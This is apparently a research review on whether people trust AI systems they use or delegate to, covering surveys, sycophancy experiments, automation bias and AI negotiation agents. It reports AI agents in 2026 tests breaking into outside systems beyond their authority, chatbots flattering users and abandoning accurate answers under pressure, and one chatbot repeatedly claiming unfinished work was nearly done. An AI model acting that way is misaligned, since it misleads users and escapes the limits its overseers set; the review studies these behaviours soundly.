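People may object to the missing effort more than to the machine. Liu, Kang and Wei (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Perceived Effort in Relationship Maintenance*, asked 208 adults to imagine that a good friend had replied to a personal message with help from AI. Participants felt less satisfied with the friendship and thought the friend had made less effort. They also reacted badly when the friend had help from another person. If people want effort, an AI agent that writes better messages won't solve the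 problem, and may make it worse by making messages even easier to send.

Machines can nevertheless write messages that comfort people. *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-generated replies made people feel more heard than human-written replies when they didn't know the source, but that labelling the replies as AI reduced this effect. A principal who wants to comfort a friend therefore has a reason to hide the AI agent's involvement. This deception would be kinder than a false rival offer, but the friend would still wrongly believe that someone had spent time thinking about her.

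People sometimes prefer to deal with a machine, especially when they expect to be judged. Employers increasingly track their employees' behaviour. In *Humans Judge, Algorithms Nudge*, Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found that people accepted tracking more readily when technology did it without human involvement, because they worried less about negative judgement and felt more in control of what they did. An employee might likewise prefer to hear from a machine that she keeps submitting her expenses late, because the machine won't think less of her.

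That finding doesn't extend easily to more serious conversations. Suppose a manager has an AI agent tell an employee that she didn't get a promotion. The agent could explain the criteria accurately and answer her questions at any hour, and she might be relieved not to have to hide her disappointment. But she may want to argue that the decision was wrong, and for that she needs someone who can change it. She may also take the manager's absence as a sign of what he thinks of her, however well the agent handles the conversation.

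Most of these studies asked people to react to a short scenario or a single message. Someone who has worked for a considerate manager for ten years might not mind an AI-written note of congratulations from that manager, and people may care less as such messages become common. They might also become suspicious of every well-written message, including those a colleague spent an hour writing.

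## Whether widespread use depends on trust

Read causally, IEEE's claim means that people will not use autonomous systems widely unless they trust them. If so, few regular users should say that they lack trust. Chatbots are the easiest place to test this, because a great many people use them and most could stop.

### Use and trust in the same surveys

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025 (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Sixty-six per cent said they intentionally used AI regularly. The researchers also asked how willing people were to trust AI, both in general and in applications such as healthcare. Overall, 46 per cent were at least somewhat willing, 35 per cent were unwilling and 19 per cent were neither.

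At least 20 per cent of the sample must therefore have used AI regularly without being willing to trust it, even if everyone willing to trust it was also a regular user. That is almost a third of the regular users, and the true share is probably higher.

The team had also surveyed 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next two years, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54 to 67 per cent, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 per cent. The share who were worried about it rose from 49 to 62 per cent. These averages don't show whether the new users were the people who had lost trust. People may also have had different systems in mind in 2022. Still, if widespread use depended on trust, we would not expect use to grow this much while trust fell.

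*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults. In February 2026, 49 per cent said they used AI chatbots, compared with 33 per cent who said in August 2024 that they had ever used one. The earlier question also counted people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, so the growth in use was probably larger than these figures suggest. The share with little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" was 59 per cent in both years.

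The heaviest users do not have the most favourable opinions either. Americans under 50 are about twice as likely as older Americans to use ChatGPT, but those under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society and themselves. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 shows how common chatbots have become, but not how many of their users trust them.

One reply is that Pew asked about the wrong kind of trust, since people can distrust a company and trust what it makes. Slachmuijlder's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes a survey of 1,052 people in 68 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI. Fifty-eight per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28 per cent for elected officials. Trust in the companies that make chatbots was 23 per cent lower than trust in the chatbots.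 If these participants are typical, many of Pew's chatbot users may trust the chatbot itself.

This reply is weaker against Gillespie and colleagues, who asked about AI rather than its makers. But their respondents had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effects on society. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, people may need to believe in a chatbot's ability before they use it, but not in its benevolence. That would count against IEEE's premise that people won't trust a system enough to use it unless it does good beyond its task.

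Distrust seems to keep some people from using chatbots. Pew gave adults who don't use them a list of five possible reasons. Sixty per cent said lack of interest was a major reason, 54 per cent cited worry about their personal information, and 45 per cent cited distrust of chatbots' accuracy. The last group is about 23 per cent of all adults. However, someone with no interest in chatbots may readily agree with any criticism of them on a list, and might not start using one even if it became more accurate.

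People use AI more in countries where they trust it more. In the emerging economies that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, 57 per cent of people were willing to trust AI and 80 per cent used it regularly, compared with 39 and 58 per cent in the advanced economies. Trust may be part of the reason for the higher use, but people in emerging economies also reported more training in AI and more benefits from it. Across the whole survey, people who had seen benefits were more likely to trust AI and to use it, so the benefits could be increasing both.

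### Why people use AI they don't trust

Gillespie and colleagues favour usefulness as the explanation. Nearly three-quarters of their respondents had experienced or observed benefits such as saving time on dull tasks. Someone who reads a drafted email before sending it can get that benefit without trusting the chatbot that wrote it. But such checking can't explain all the use, because two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it.

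People may also keep using a chatbot because it makes them feel more in control of their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. A business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it told her several times that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she felt that over time it had helped her achieve much more, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student discovered that a chatbot had made up a key figure in its investment advice. He told the researchers, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," and he also kept using the chatbot.

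These interviews show that people can use a system heavily without trusting it, but not how many do. Beacock and colleagues recruited only daily users, so the study left out anyone who had given up after a bad error. They caution that feeling more capable may not make someone more capable in the long run. Four of the nine authors work for Google, which makes a chatbot.

Price matters because people can try a free product with little commitment. Gillespie and colleagues report that most employees who used AI at work chose free public tools over any that their employer provided. A doubtful user can try such a tool for an afternoon without paying, although she may give away more data than she realises.

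The popularity of free tools also suggests that people use AI at work only partly because their employers tell them to. Almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. Informal pressure may matter more than orders, since half felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI.

Some people have no real choice about using automated systems. Search engines show AI summaries above their results whether or not users want them, and 60 per cent of Americans told Pew that they read these summaries. Public services could leave even less choice. In *How might artificial intelligence affect the trustworthiness of public service delivery?*, a report by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, workshop participants imagined a future in which people had to hand over biometric data to use automated services. Anyone who refused would have to wait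 for a person, and participants thought it wrong to make them wait longer. Nearly everyone might use such a service, including people who deeply distrusted it.

Habit is also a plausible explanation, but none of these surveys measured it. To separate habit from usefulness, a researcher would need to see whether people stay with a chatbot after a better one appears.

### Letting an AI agent act

Most of these answers are probably about chatbots. When Pew asked Americans for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots and fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI agents. People might need more trust before they let an AI agent act for them, because delegation, unlike advice, commits them before they can judge the result.

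The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* surveyed more than a thousand people around the world, and its results fit the idea that widespread use depends on trust. Fifty-three per cent of those aged 18 to 35 used AI daily, as did 42 per cent of older adults, but hardly anyone had let it handle their money. About eight in ten preferred a system that asks permission before acting in high-stakes situations, even if that made it slower. The organisation published these early findings without the question wordings, so it isn't clear how much the questions encouraged cautious answers. People may also not have let AI handle their money because few products had that feature.

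Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked about delegation in more detail. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, and paid each $10. They wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and each participant judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area, for a total of 2,601 judgements. The main question was how much of a task participants would want an AI system to do, supposing it could do the whole task. The five possible answers ran from "None" (scored 0) to "The entire amount" (scored 4). Participants also said how much they would pay for an automated version of the task.

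| Area | Example of a task | Average preference for automation (0 to 4) | Median one-off payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 | $5 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning | Making flashcards and quizzes | 2.26 | $10 |
| Household | Adjusting heating and lighting | 2.09 | $10 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 | $10 |
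| Workplace | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 | $15 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 | $10 |
| Creative work | Editing videos | 1.93 | $10 |
| Mental health | Finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 | $5 |

Participants wanted the AI agent to do the whole task in 15 per cent of the judgements, and none of it in 16 per cent. They refused all help most often with mental health (32 per cent). For personal finance, 17 per cent wanted complete automation and 19 per cent wanted none. This is more enthusiasm for automating finance than the Collective Intelligence Project found, but the financial scenarios were mostly about analysing accounts and planning budgets, and none involved the AI agent moving large sums of money.

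The order of the areas also depends on which tasks the researchers chose. Yankouskaya, Almourad and Liebherr analysed answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries about giving AI four social roles. People were most willing to accept AI as a companion, followed by mental-health adviser, teacher and doctor. Mental health came last among Wheeler and colleagues' nine areas but second of the four roles here, probably because it was compared with such different alternatives in the two studies.

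Trust was closely associated with delegation. Wheeler and colleagues asked, "How much do you trust an AI agent to complete this task for you?", with five answers from "Not at all" to "Completely". Each step up was associated with a 0.47-point rise in the preference for automation, after the researchers controlled for the area of life, expected savings, worries about privacy and other factors. Across the whole scale, the rise was 1.9 points out of a possible 4. The difference between no expected savings and the largest possible savings was associated with a rise of only 0.3 points. Worries about privacy made no measurable difference after the researchers controlled for the other factors.

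People with more trust were also more likely to be willing to pay something, but trust wasn't associated with how much they would pay. This may help explain why people use free chatbots they don't trust. If an AI agent cost $20 a month, fewer of these people might use it.

The survey offers less evidence about machine representatives, because the AI agent dealt with other people in only a few scenarios, such as talking to customer service, arranging an appointment or chasing a lost suitcase. No participant had to decide whether to let it negotiate over a house. The sample was also unusually comfortable with AI. Sixty-two per cent had a positive attitude towards it, and more than half used a chatbot or similar tool at least daily.

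### Why the association doesn't show that trust comes first

People may start delegating to an AI agent before they trust it. Suppose a father in a hurry lets an AI agent book his family's flights, though he has no particular trust in it. The trip goes well, so he lets it book the next one. If Wheeler and colleagues then surveyed him, he would report high trust and a strong wish to delegate. Their results are consistent with cases like his, because people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated.

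A third factor could also produce both answers. Someone who believes AI agents are very good at comparing train times will probably trust one with her commute and want it to do the work. Changing her trust without changing that belief might have no effect on what she delegates. Wheeler and colleagues didn't ask separately how competent participants thought the AI agent was.

The survey may have strengthened the association. Participants always said how much they wanted to automate before they rated their trust. Someone who had just said they would hand over the entire task might have felt inconsistent saying they didn't trust the AI agent to do it. All the tasks were also hypothetical, so participants risked nothing by expressing either opinion.

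Similar doubts apply to Yankouskaya and colleagues' finding that trust in online information was the strongest predictor of willingness to hand over all four roles. Trust in online information differs from trust in an AI agent and may reflect a general ease with technology.

People who keep the final decision may also be able to use AI agents without trusting them much. One participant in Wheeler and colleagues' survey wanted an AI agent to find appointment times but ask for her approval before confirming any. She would have to trust it with her calendar, but not with the choice of time.

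It is hard to say how many people want this arrangement. When Wheeler and colleagues asked participants to describe in their own words how the AI should do a task, only 9 per cent of the answers explicitly included a right to approve or overrule it. But they asked only people who wanted some automation, and many of the tasks were minor. The Collective Intelligence Project, by contrast, gave people options to choose from in cases where money or medical care was at stake, and eight in ten wanted AI agents to ask first. People may not think of requiring approval until someone mentions what could go wrong.

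### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI reported that in July 2026 AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. In both cases, AI agents had acted outside their authority. These events are a rough natural test of whether the use of AI agents depends on trust. If it does, people who heard the news should have trusted the agents less and then taken back permissions, such as access to their email or a payment card.

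Pew ran its survey in February, too early to show whether this happened. Wheeler and colleagues stopped collecting answers in July, when the news was only beginning to come out, and they questioned each person once. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users in September suggests that people did not abandon chatbots in large numbers. But the figure would be the same if those users kept asking for recipes while refusing to let an AI agent access their bank accounts.

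Even a survey that repeated the same questions in the autumn would be difficult to interpret. The AI agents that broke out were being tested, so a customer might reasonably decide that the news had little to do with the agent that books her train tickets. The companies also changed what they offered. According to press reports, OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved a model it had planned to release in October. If people delegated less afterwards, the reduced offering could be one reason. A provider might also make its AI agents ask for approval more often, so they would do less alone even if no customer had lost trust.

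A better comparison would use people who kept the same product and settings throughout, and check whether those who had heard about the incidents withdrew more permissions than those who hadn't. People who follow such news may already be more cautious, so the researchers would need to know which permissions each person had granted before July.

### What would settle it

The strong causal reading, that widespread use requires trust, is wrong for chatbots, because people already use them very widely and a large share of users don't trust them. A weaker version, that more trust would bring in more users, may still be true. For AI agents that act alone, even the strong version could be right, because it predicts the known association between trust and use, and hardly anyone has yet let an agent handle anything expensive. IEEE's claim also still stands on its quality and normative readings, which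 surveys of how many people use AI can't test.

A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, could test whether trust leads people to use AI agents more. Wheeler and colleagues also call for research that follows people over time. Researchers could follow 2,000 customers of one AI agent for a year, asking each month how much they trusted it with email, bookings and purchases, and checking their account settings to see what it could do without asking. If customers usually came to trust the agent more before they gave it more freedom, that would support the causal reading, but if they usually gave it more freedom first, trust would look more like a result of experience.

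Even if trust rises before delegation does, the rise in trust may not have caused the rise in delegation, because an improved version of the AI agent might raise trust in March and lead people to delegate more in April. The researchers could address this by showing a random half of the customers the results of independent tests of the agent. If the results were good, those customers should come to trust it more than the others, although the agent, its price and its usefulness would be the same for everyone. If they then let it spend $200 without asking while the other half kept the limit at $50, trust would be the likely cause.

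## Whether trust follows how well a system behaves

IEEE's argument also assumes that people will come to trust a system that treats them well. That depends on whether people base their trust on what a system does or mainly on its manner.

### What calibrated trust is worth

Suppose a bookshop owner gets 200 emails a week, half about orders and half claiming refunds. An AI system suggests how to handle each one. It is correct for 90 per cent of the order emails and 60 per cent of the refund claims, while she is correct for 75 per cent of both when she works alone.

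| What she does | Orders right (of 100) | Refunds right (of 100) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every suggestion | 90 | 60 | 75% |
| Ignores every suggestion | 75 | 75 | 75% |
| Accepts suggestions about orders only | 90 | 75 | 82.5% |
| Accepts suggestions about refunds only | 75 | 60 | 67.5% |

Complete trust and complete distrust give her the same accuracy, although trust saves her time. She is more accurate only if she trusts the system about orders and not about refunds, which is what Lee and See meant by specificity. A survey of her overall trust would not distinguish the best policy from the worst, because she accepts half the suggestions under both.

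### The Air Force's study of benevolence

From 2012 to 2015, the US Air Force funded research on whether people need to believe an autonomous system is benevolent before they rely on it. *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems* (Atkinson, 2015) describes the results.

According to Atkinson, to see a machine as benevolent, a person must believe that it wishes them well, won't exploit their dependence on it, and has no hidden ill will. They will be more convinced if it acts against its own interest. Disaster victims, for example, sometimes cooperate with a rescuer only because they can see he is risking his life for them. A robot has no life to risk, so it is unclear how it could offer the same evidence.

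In a survey, 31 people who worked on autonomous systems or made decisions about them rated the importance of 28 qualities, such as achieving the desired result and communicating clearly. They then chose a human, a machine or "either" in six imaginary situations: a taxi ride, investing a relative's money, shoulder surgery, care for an elderly mother, a train crash with hazardous cargo, and a disaster at sea. The situations differed in their risks and in how competent, predictable and open the machine was, but not in how benevolent it was.

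Participants rated three qualities highest: not harming people, achieving the result, and doing no harm when something goes wrong. None of these ratings was significantly correlated with their choices in any situation. Participants also rated the machines' goodwill, competence and trustworthiness, and those ratings didn't correlate with their choices either. Perceived benefit correlated with their choices in four of the six situations, with coefficients between 0.48 and 0.63.

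This is weak evidence that benevolence doesn't matter. Participants gave a single goodwill rating to all the machines together, although they might have thought the caregiver kind and the stock trader ruthless. With only 31 people, a correlation had to reach about 0.36 to be significant, so the survey could easily have missed a smaller one. It could also have produced false positives, since nine of the 168 correlations between the 28 qualities and the six choices were significant, and about eight would be expected by chance.

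The project's second study would have been a more direct test. Atkinson and his colleagues built a simulated warehouse disaster in which a robot offered to rescue the participant, to see whether people would cooperate more with a robot that seemed benevolent. The project ended before the trials were complete.

### Flattery and the appearance of good will

Newer experiments vary how well-disposed a machine seems, mostly by changing how much a chatbot agrees with its users. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters people or takes their side when disagreeing would help them more.

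*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured two kinds of trust separately. Performance trust is confidence in a system's capability and reliability, and moral trust is the belief that it has integrity. Participants had more of both in a sycophantic chatbot than in a non-sycophantic one, and they rated the quality of its responses 9 per cent higher. Agreeing with people therefore made them think better of the chatbot's ability, though agreement is not evidence of ability.

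People also choose flattery after trying the alternatives. In one of the studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice, so they may have known they were choosing flattery rather than better advice.

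Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used standing instructions to create several versions of a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The instructions for the "objective" version put accuracy before agreement but required it to stay respectful. Those for the "hard-sycophantic" version put agreement before accuracy, and the baseline had no special instructions. They ran standard tests on the versions before any participants used them. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers and argued for a wrong or different one.

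| Version of GPT-5.4-mini | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate under pressure | Participants' trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% | Lower than baseline |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% | – |
| Hard-sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% | No significant difference from baseline |

Two groups of about 200 people then used the chatbots, one to discuss policy questions and the other to get feedback on emails they had written. They trusted the objective version less than the baseline, and found it less respectful and less satisfying than any other version. The version people used did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were.

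These participants couldn't see how accurate each version was, so their answers don't show that people prefer inaccurate machines. They discussed questions with no answer to look up, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, and the accuracy figures come from the separate tests. They could see that one chatbot disagreed with them more, and they trusted it less. In ordinary use, people often can't judge a chatbot's accuracy either, since they tend to ask about things they don't already know.

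People seem to accept only so much flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies to someone describing a conflict at work or in private life. The replies ranged from critical through neutral and affirmative to "hyper-sycophantic". Quality ratings rose as the replies became less critical, then fell once they became sycophantic. In most conditions, people didn't find the most flattering replies the warmest.

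These results fit together reasonably well if people dislike bluntness, like support and distrust gushing. A provider that adjusted its chatbot to please customers would then end up with moderate flattery, which is harder to notice than extreme flattery. GPT-5.4-mini may already be near that level, since making it more sycophantic did not significantly increase people's trust in it.

### What warmth does to accuracy

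A friendly manner may do harm by changing the content of a chatbot's answers, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer without changing their meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small-2409, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o-2024-08-06.

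The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. The increase was larger with users who may have most needed a reliable answer. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user said they were sad.

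Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training alone doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates. Except for the smallest, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A provider that ran only those tests could therefore release a warmer but less accurate model without noticing. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

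The study did not measure whether people trusted the warm models more. Raters did find them warmer, and the flattery experiments suggest that many users would have trusted them at least as much. All five models date from 2024, and nobody has shown that newer ones lose as much accuracy when trained to be warm. GPT-5.4-mini was right only 59.6 per cent of the time under pressure, which suggests that newer models can still give in to users. But it is a small model and was tested differently, so the figures can't show whether the problem is shrinking.

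Warmth and accuracy may not always conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but they have not tested this.

Good conduct sometimes means telling people what they don't want to hear, which is a problem for IEEE's argument. Suppose one AI agent correctly tells a man that his piano is worth $1,200, and another says $1,800. He may well hire the second, and learn only after a month without offers that the first was right. None of these experiments lasted long enough for participants to find out in this way. A proper test of IEEE's premise would keep tone and skill the same, vary whether the system really served its users, and let them discover the difference from the results.

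### How experience changes trust

If people learn quickly from results, a bad first impression of an honest system matters less. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a study of how fast they learn. In it, 240 American adults did three kinds of task with the same simulated AI assistant, which was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on planning a day's travel and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying orders. In each round they answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

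The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In this setting it gives:

new estimate = old estimate + (result − old estimate) ÷ (*n* + 1)

The result is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *n* is the number of past observations that the old estimate counts as. Suppose the bookshop owner expects the system to be right 80 per cent of the time, and is as sure of this as if she had seen nine results (*n* = 9). When the system makes a mistake, her estimate should fall by 80 ÷ 10, or 8 points, to 72. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far, which would leave her at 76. Biswas and colleagues worked out *n* by asking each person how one right or wrong answer would change their estimate, so people adjusted less than their own stated expectations implied.

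People also carried expectations from one task to the next, although the tasks had little in common. Someone who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher. Suppose the bookshop owner would have guessed that the system judged 70 per cent of refund claims correctly. If its work on orders raised her opinion of it by 30 points, she would guess 79 per cent instead. That is above her own accuracy of 75 per cent, so she would start accepting its refund suggestions and do worse than before.

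People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they delegated to it. With self-confidence held constant, a rise in that belief from 50 to 90 per cent roughly doubled the odds that they would let the AI answer. An equal rise in confidence in their own ability cut those odds by nearly half. Before people had any evidence of the AI's accuracy, each extra point on a five-point scale of general readiness to trust automation went with an estimate about 8 points higher.

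These participants had unusually good conditions for learning because they saw the correct answer every time. Someone who delegates a negotiation gets no such feedback and may not notice that a weaker AI agent has represented her, so her trust could stay wrong for much longer.

### Plans that look right

One safeguard is to have an AI agent write out its plan and wait for approval. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people on six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying by credit card. The agents made a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The study varied how much participants took part in each stage. The arrangement worked well when the plan was good and people stayed involved where necessary while the agent carried it out. But participants too readily trusted poor plans that looked plausible.

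Language models write fluently whether or not they have understood the task, so fluent writing is weak evidence that a plan is good. A father might quickly approve "find the cheapest return flights, book four seats, add them to the calendar" because the plan doesn't mention that the cheapest return flight lands two days after school starts. He would be more likely to catch the mistake if the AI agent showed him the dates and the total price just before paying.

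### Automation bias and the decline of vigilance

People who use a machine regularly tend to check it less. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to errors of omission, as when a pharmacist misses a dangerous combination of drugs because the software raised no alert, and errors of commission, as when she changes a correct prescription because the software wrongly flagged it.

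*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a simulated flight task in which participants with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid monitored worse than participants without one. They missed events that the aid didn't report, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled studies of medical decision aids and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

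Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that complacency and bias affect experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent them. Vigilance declines most when other work competes for attention, which is a serious problem for delegation, since people usually delegate because they have other work to do.

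Lower vigilance can cancel out an improvement in the machine. Suppose an AI agent makes mistakes in 10 of every 100 invoices, and a bookkeeper catches eight of them. The provider improves the agent until it makes only four mistakes per 100. The bookkeeper now sees so few that she skims, and she catches two. Two bad invoices get through in both cases. She saved time, and it was reasonable to check a better system less. But if one of the remaining mistakes is a payment of $40,000 to the wrong account, the average error rate is a poor guide to how carefully she should check.

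### What reduces misplaced trust

The least demanding remedy is for a system to say when it is unsure. Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some of its wrong ones. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Expressing doubt helps only if the system is less accurate when it says it is unsure. If it hedges every answer, people will presumably learn to ignore the hedge.

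Explanations have been less helpful. Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. The bookshop owner would then accept more suggestions about refunds as well as about orders. An explanation is more useful if it is easy to check. She can look up both numbers in "The customer bought this 45 days ago and the limit is 30", but "this claim resembles others that were invalid" contains nothing she can look up.

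A third approach makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by having them decide for themselves before they see the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The designs reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers, but people gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need such designs less than others do.

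Forced reflection also takes time. If the bookshop owner spends a minute on each refund claim instead of accepting the system's suggestion, she loses 100 minutes a week and gets 15 more of them right. That is nearly seven minutes for each mistake avoided, which would be sensible for a $500 first edition but not for a $5 paperback. She would gain nothing on average by doing the same for orders, where the system is better than she is.

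She could make that distinction herself if the provider published the system's accuracy for each kind of task. Biswas and colleagues recommend this, along with a running record such as "8 of 10 answers verified", though their experiment didn't test either. Checking this information would take the owner almost no time, but the provider would have to measure its product on each kind of task and tell customers where it performs badly.

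Providers can also make the system less sycophantic. In the tests by Naveed and Fain, instructing GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first raised its accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points over the baseline. Such an instruction is easy to write, but users found the objective version least satisfying. A provider that chooses its designs by customer ratings will therefore tend to drop both this remedy and forced reflection, even if they work.

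## How faithfully machines represent people in bargaining and public deliberation

People need to know how faithfully a machine represents them to judge how much to trust it. But if an AI agent sells a woman's desk for $40, she can't look up what price she would have agreed to herself. Researchers have therefore had to measure faithfulness in other ways, in office markets, scripted negotiations and online deliberation.

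### What negotiating software lacked in 2017

In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, Baarslag, Kaisers, Gerding and colleagues (2017) asked why software that bargained well in research competitions rarely bargained for people in real life. It could not even renew a mobile phone contract. They concluded that the software did not represent its users accurately, lacked a long-term perspective and did not have its users' trust.

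Programs in negotiation competitions chose their own tactics, but their designers gave them a complete list of the user's preferences. Real users can't supply such a list, and they soon tire of questions. Baarslag and colleagues proposed that software should ask questions during the negotiation, and only when the answer is likely to help enough to justify bothering the user.

For example, an AI agent choosing a phone contract for a man could ask him whether he will travel abroad. Plan A costs $25 a month. Plan B costs $32 but includes roaming, which would be worth $20 a month to him if he travels. The agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he will. If it doesn't ask, it should pick Plan A, because roaming is worth only $6 a month on average and costs $7. If it asks and he says yes, it picks Plan B, and he is $13 a month better off than with Plan A. Asking is therefore worth 30 per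 cent of $13, or $3.90 a month, which is nearly $47 a year. If the chance of travel were 2 per cent, asking would be worth about $3 a year, and the agent probably shouldn't ask.

The long-term perspective matters because people who deal with each other repeatedly can trade favours. A household might give its neighbour spare electricity tonight in return for some next week. But preferences drift over weeks and months, so software that relies on a user's old answers will bargain for things the user no longer wants. Baarslag and colleagues thought users would trust software with control only if they understood the possible consequences for themselves, for instance through a guaranteed worst price.

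Language models have since changed the first of these most. In 2017, experts had to translate a user's interests into a formal description of what was being negotiated, and Baarslag and colleagues expected this to become a profession. A language model can instead interview the user and bargain in ordinary language. There has been less progress on the long-term perspective, and the bargaining experiments described below cover at most a week of trading. Trust is now less of an obstacle, at least among volunteers, but their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well a machine represented them.

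### A week of trading in Anthropic's office

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market in its San Francisco office in which AI agents did all the trading. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes the results. Sixty-nine employees volunteered. Each had a budget of $100, which the company paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each volunteer's answers became their agent's standing instructions.

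The AI agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging system, with no set procedure for making offers. Nobody could step in or approve a deal, an arrangement that Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment. The agents listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

Anthropic ran three other markets alongside the real one, with the same people and goods, but none of their deals took effect. In the real market and one of the others, all the AI agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know which market was real until they had answered a survey. Because the same person could have Opus in one market and Haiku in another,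 Anthropic could compare the models while keeping that person's goods and instructions the same.

In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
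| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

These effects are large for such cheap goods. The median price was $12, so the extra $2.68 was about a fifth of a typical sale. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. The price estimates may be somewhat too high, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but the AI agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus was also better at finding keen buyers, part of the $2.68 came from finding them rather than from haggling.

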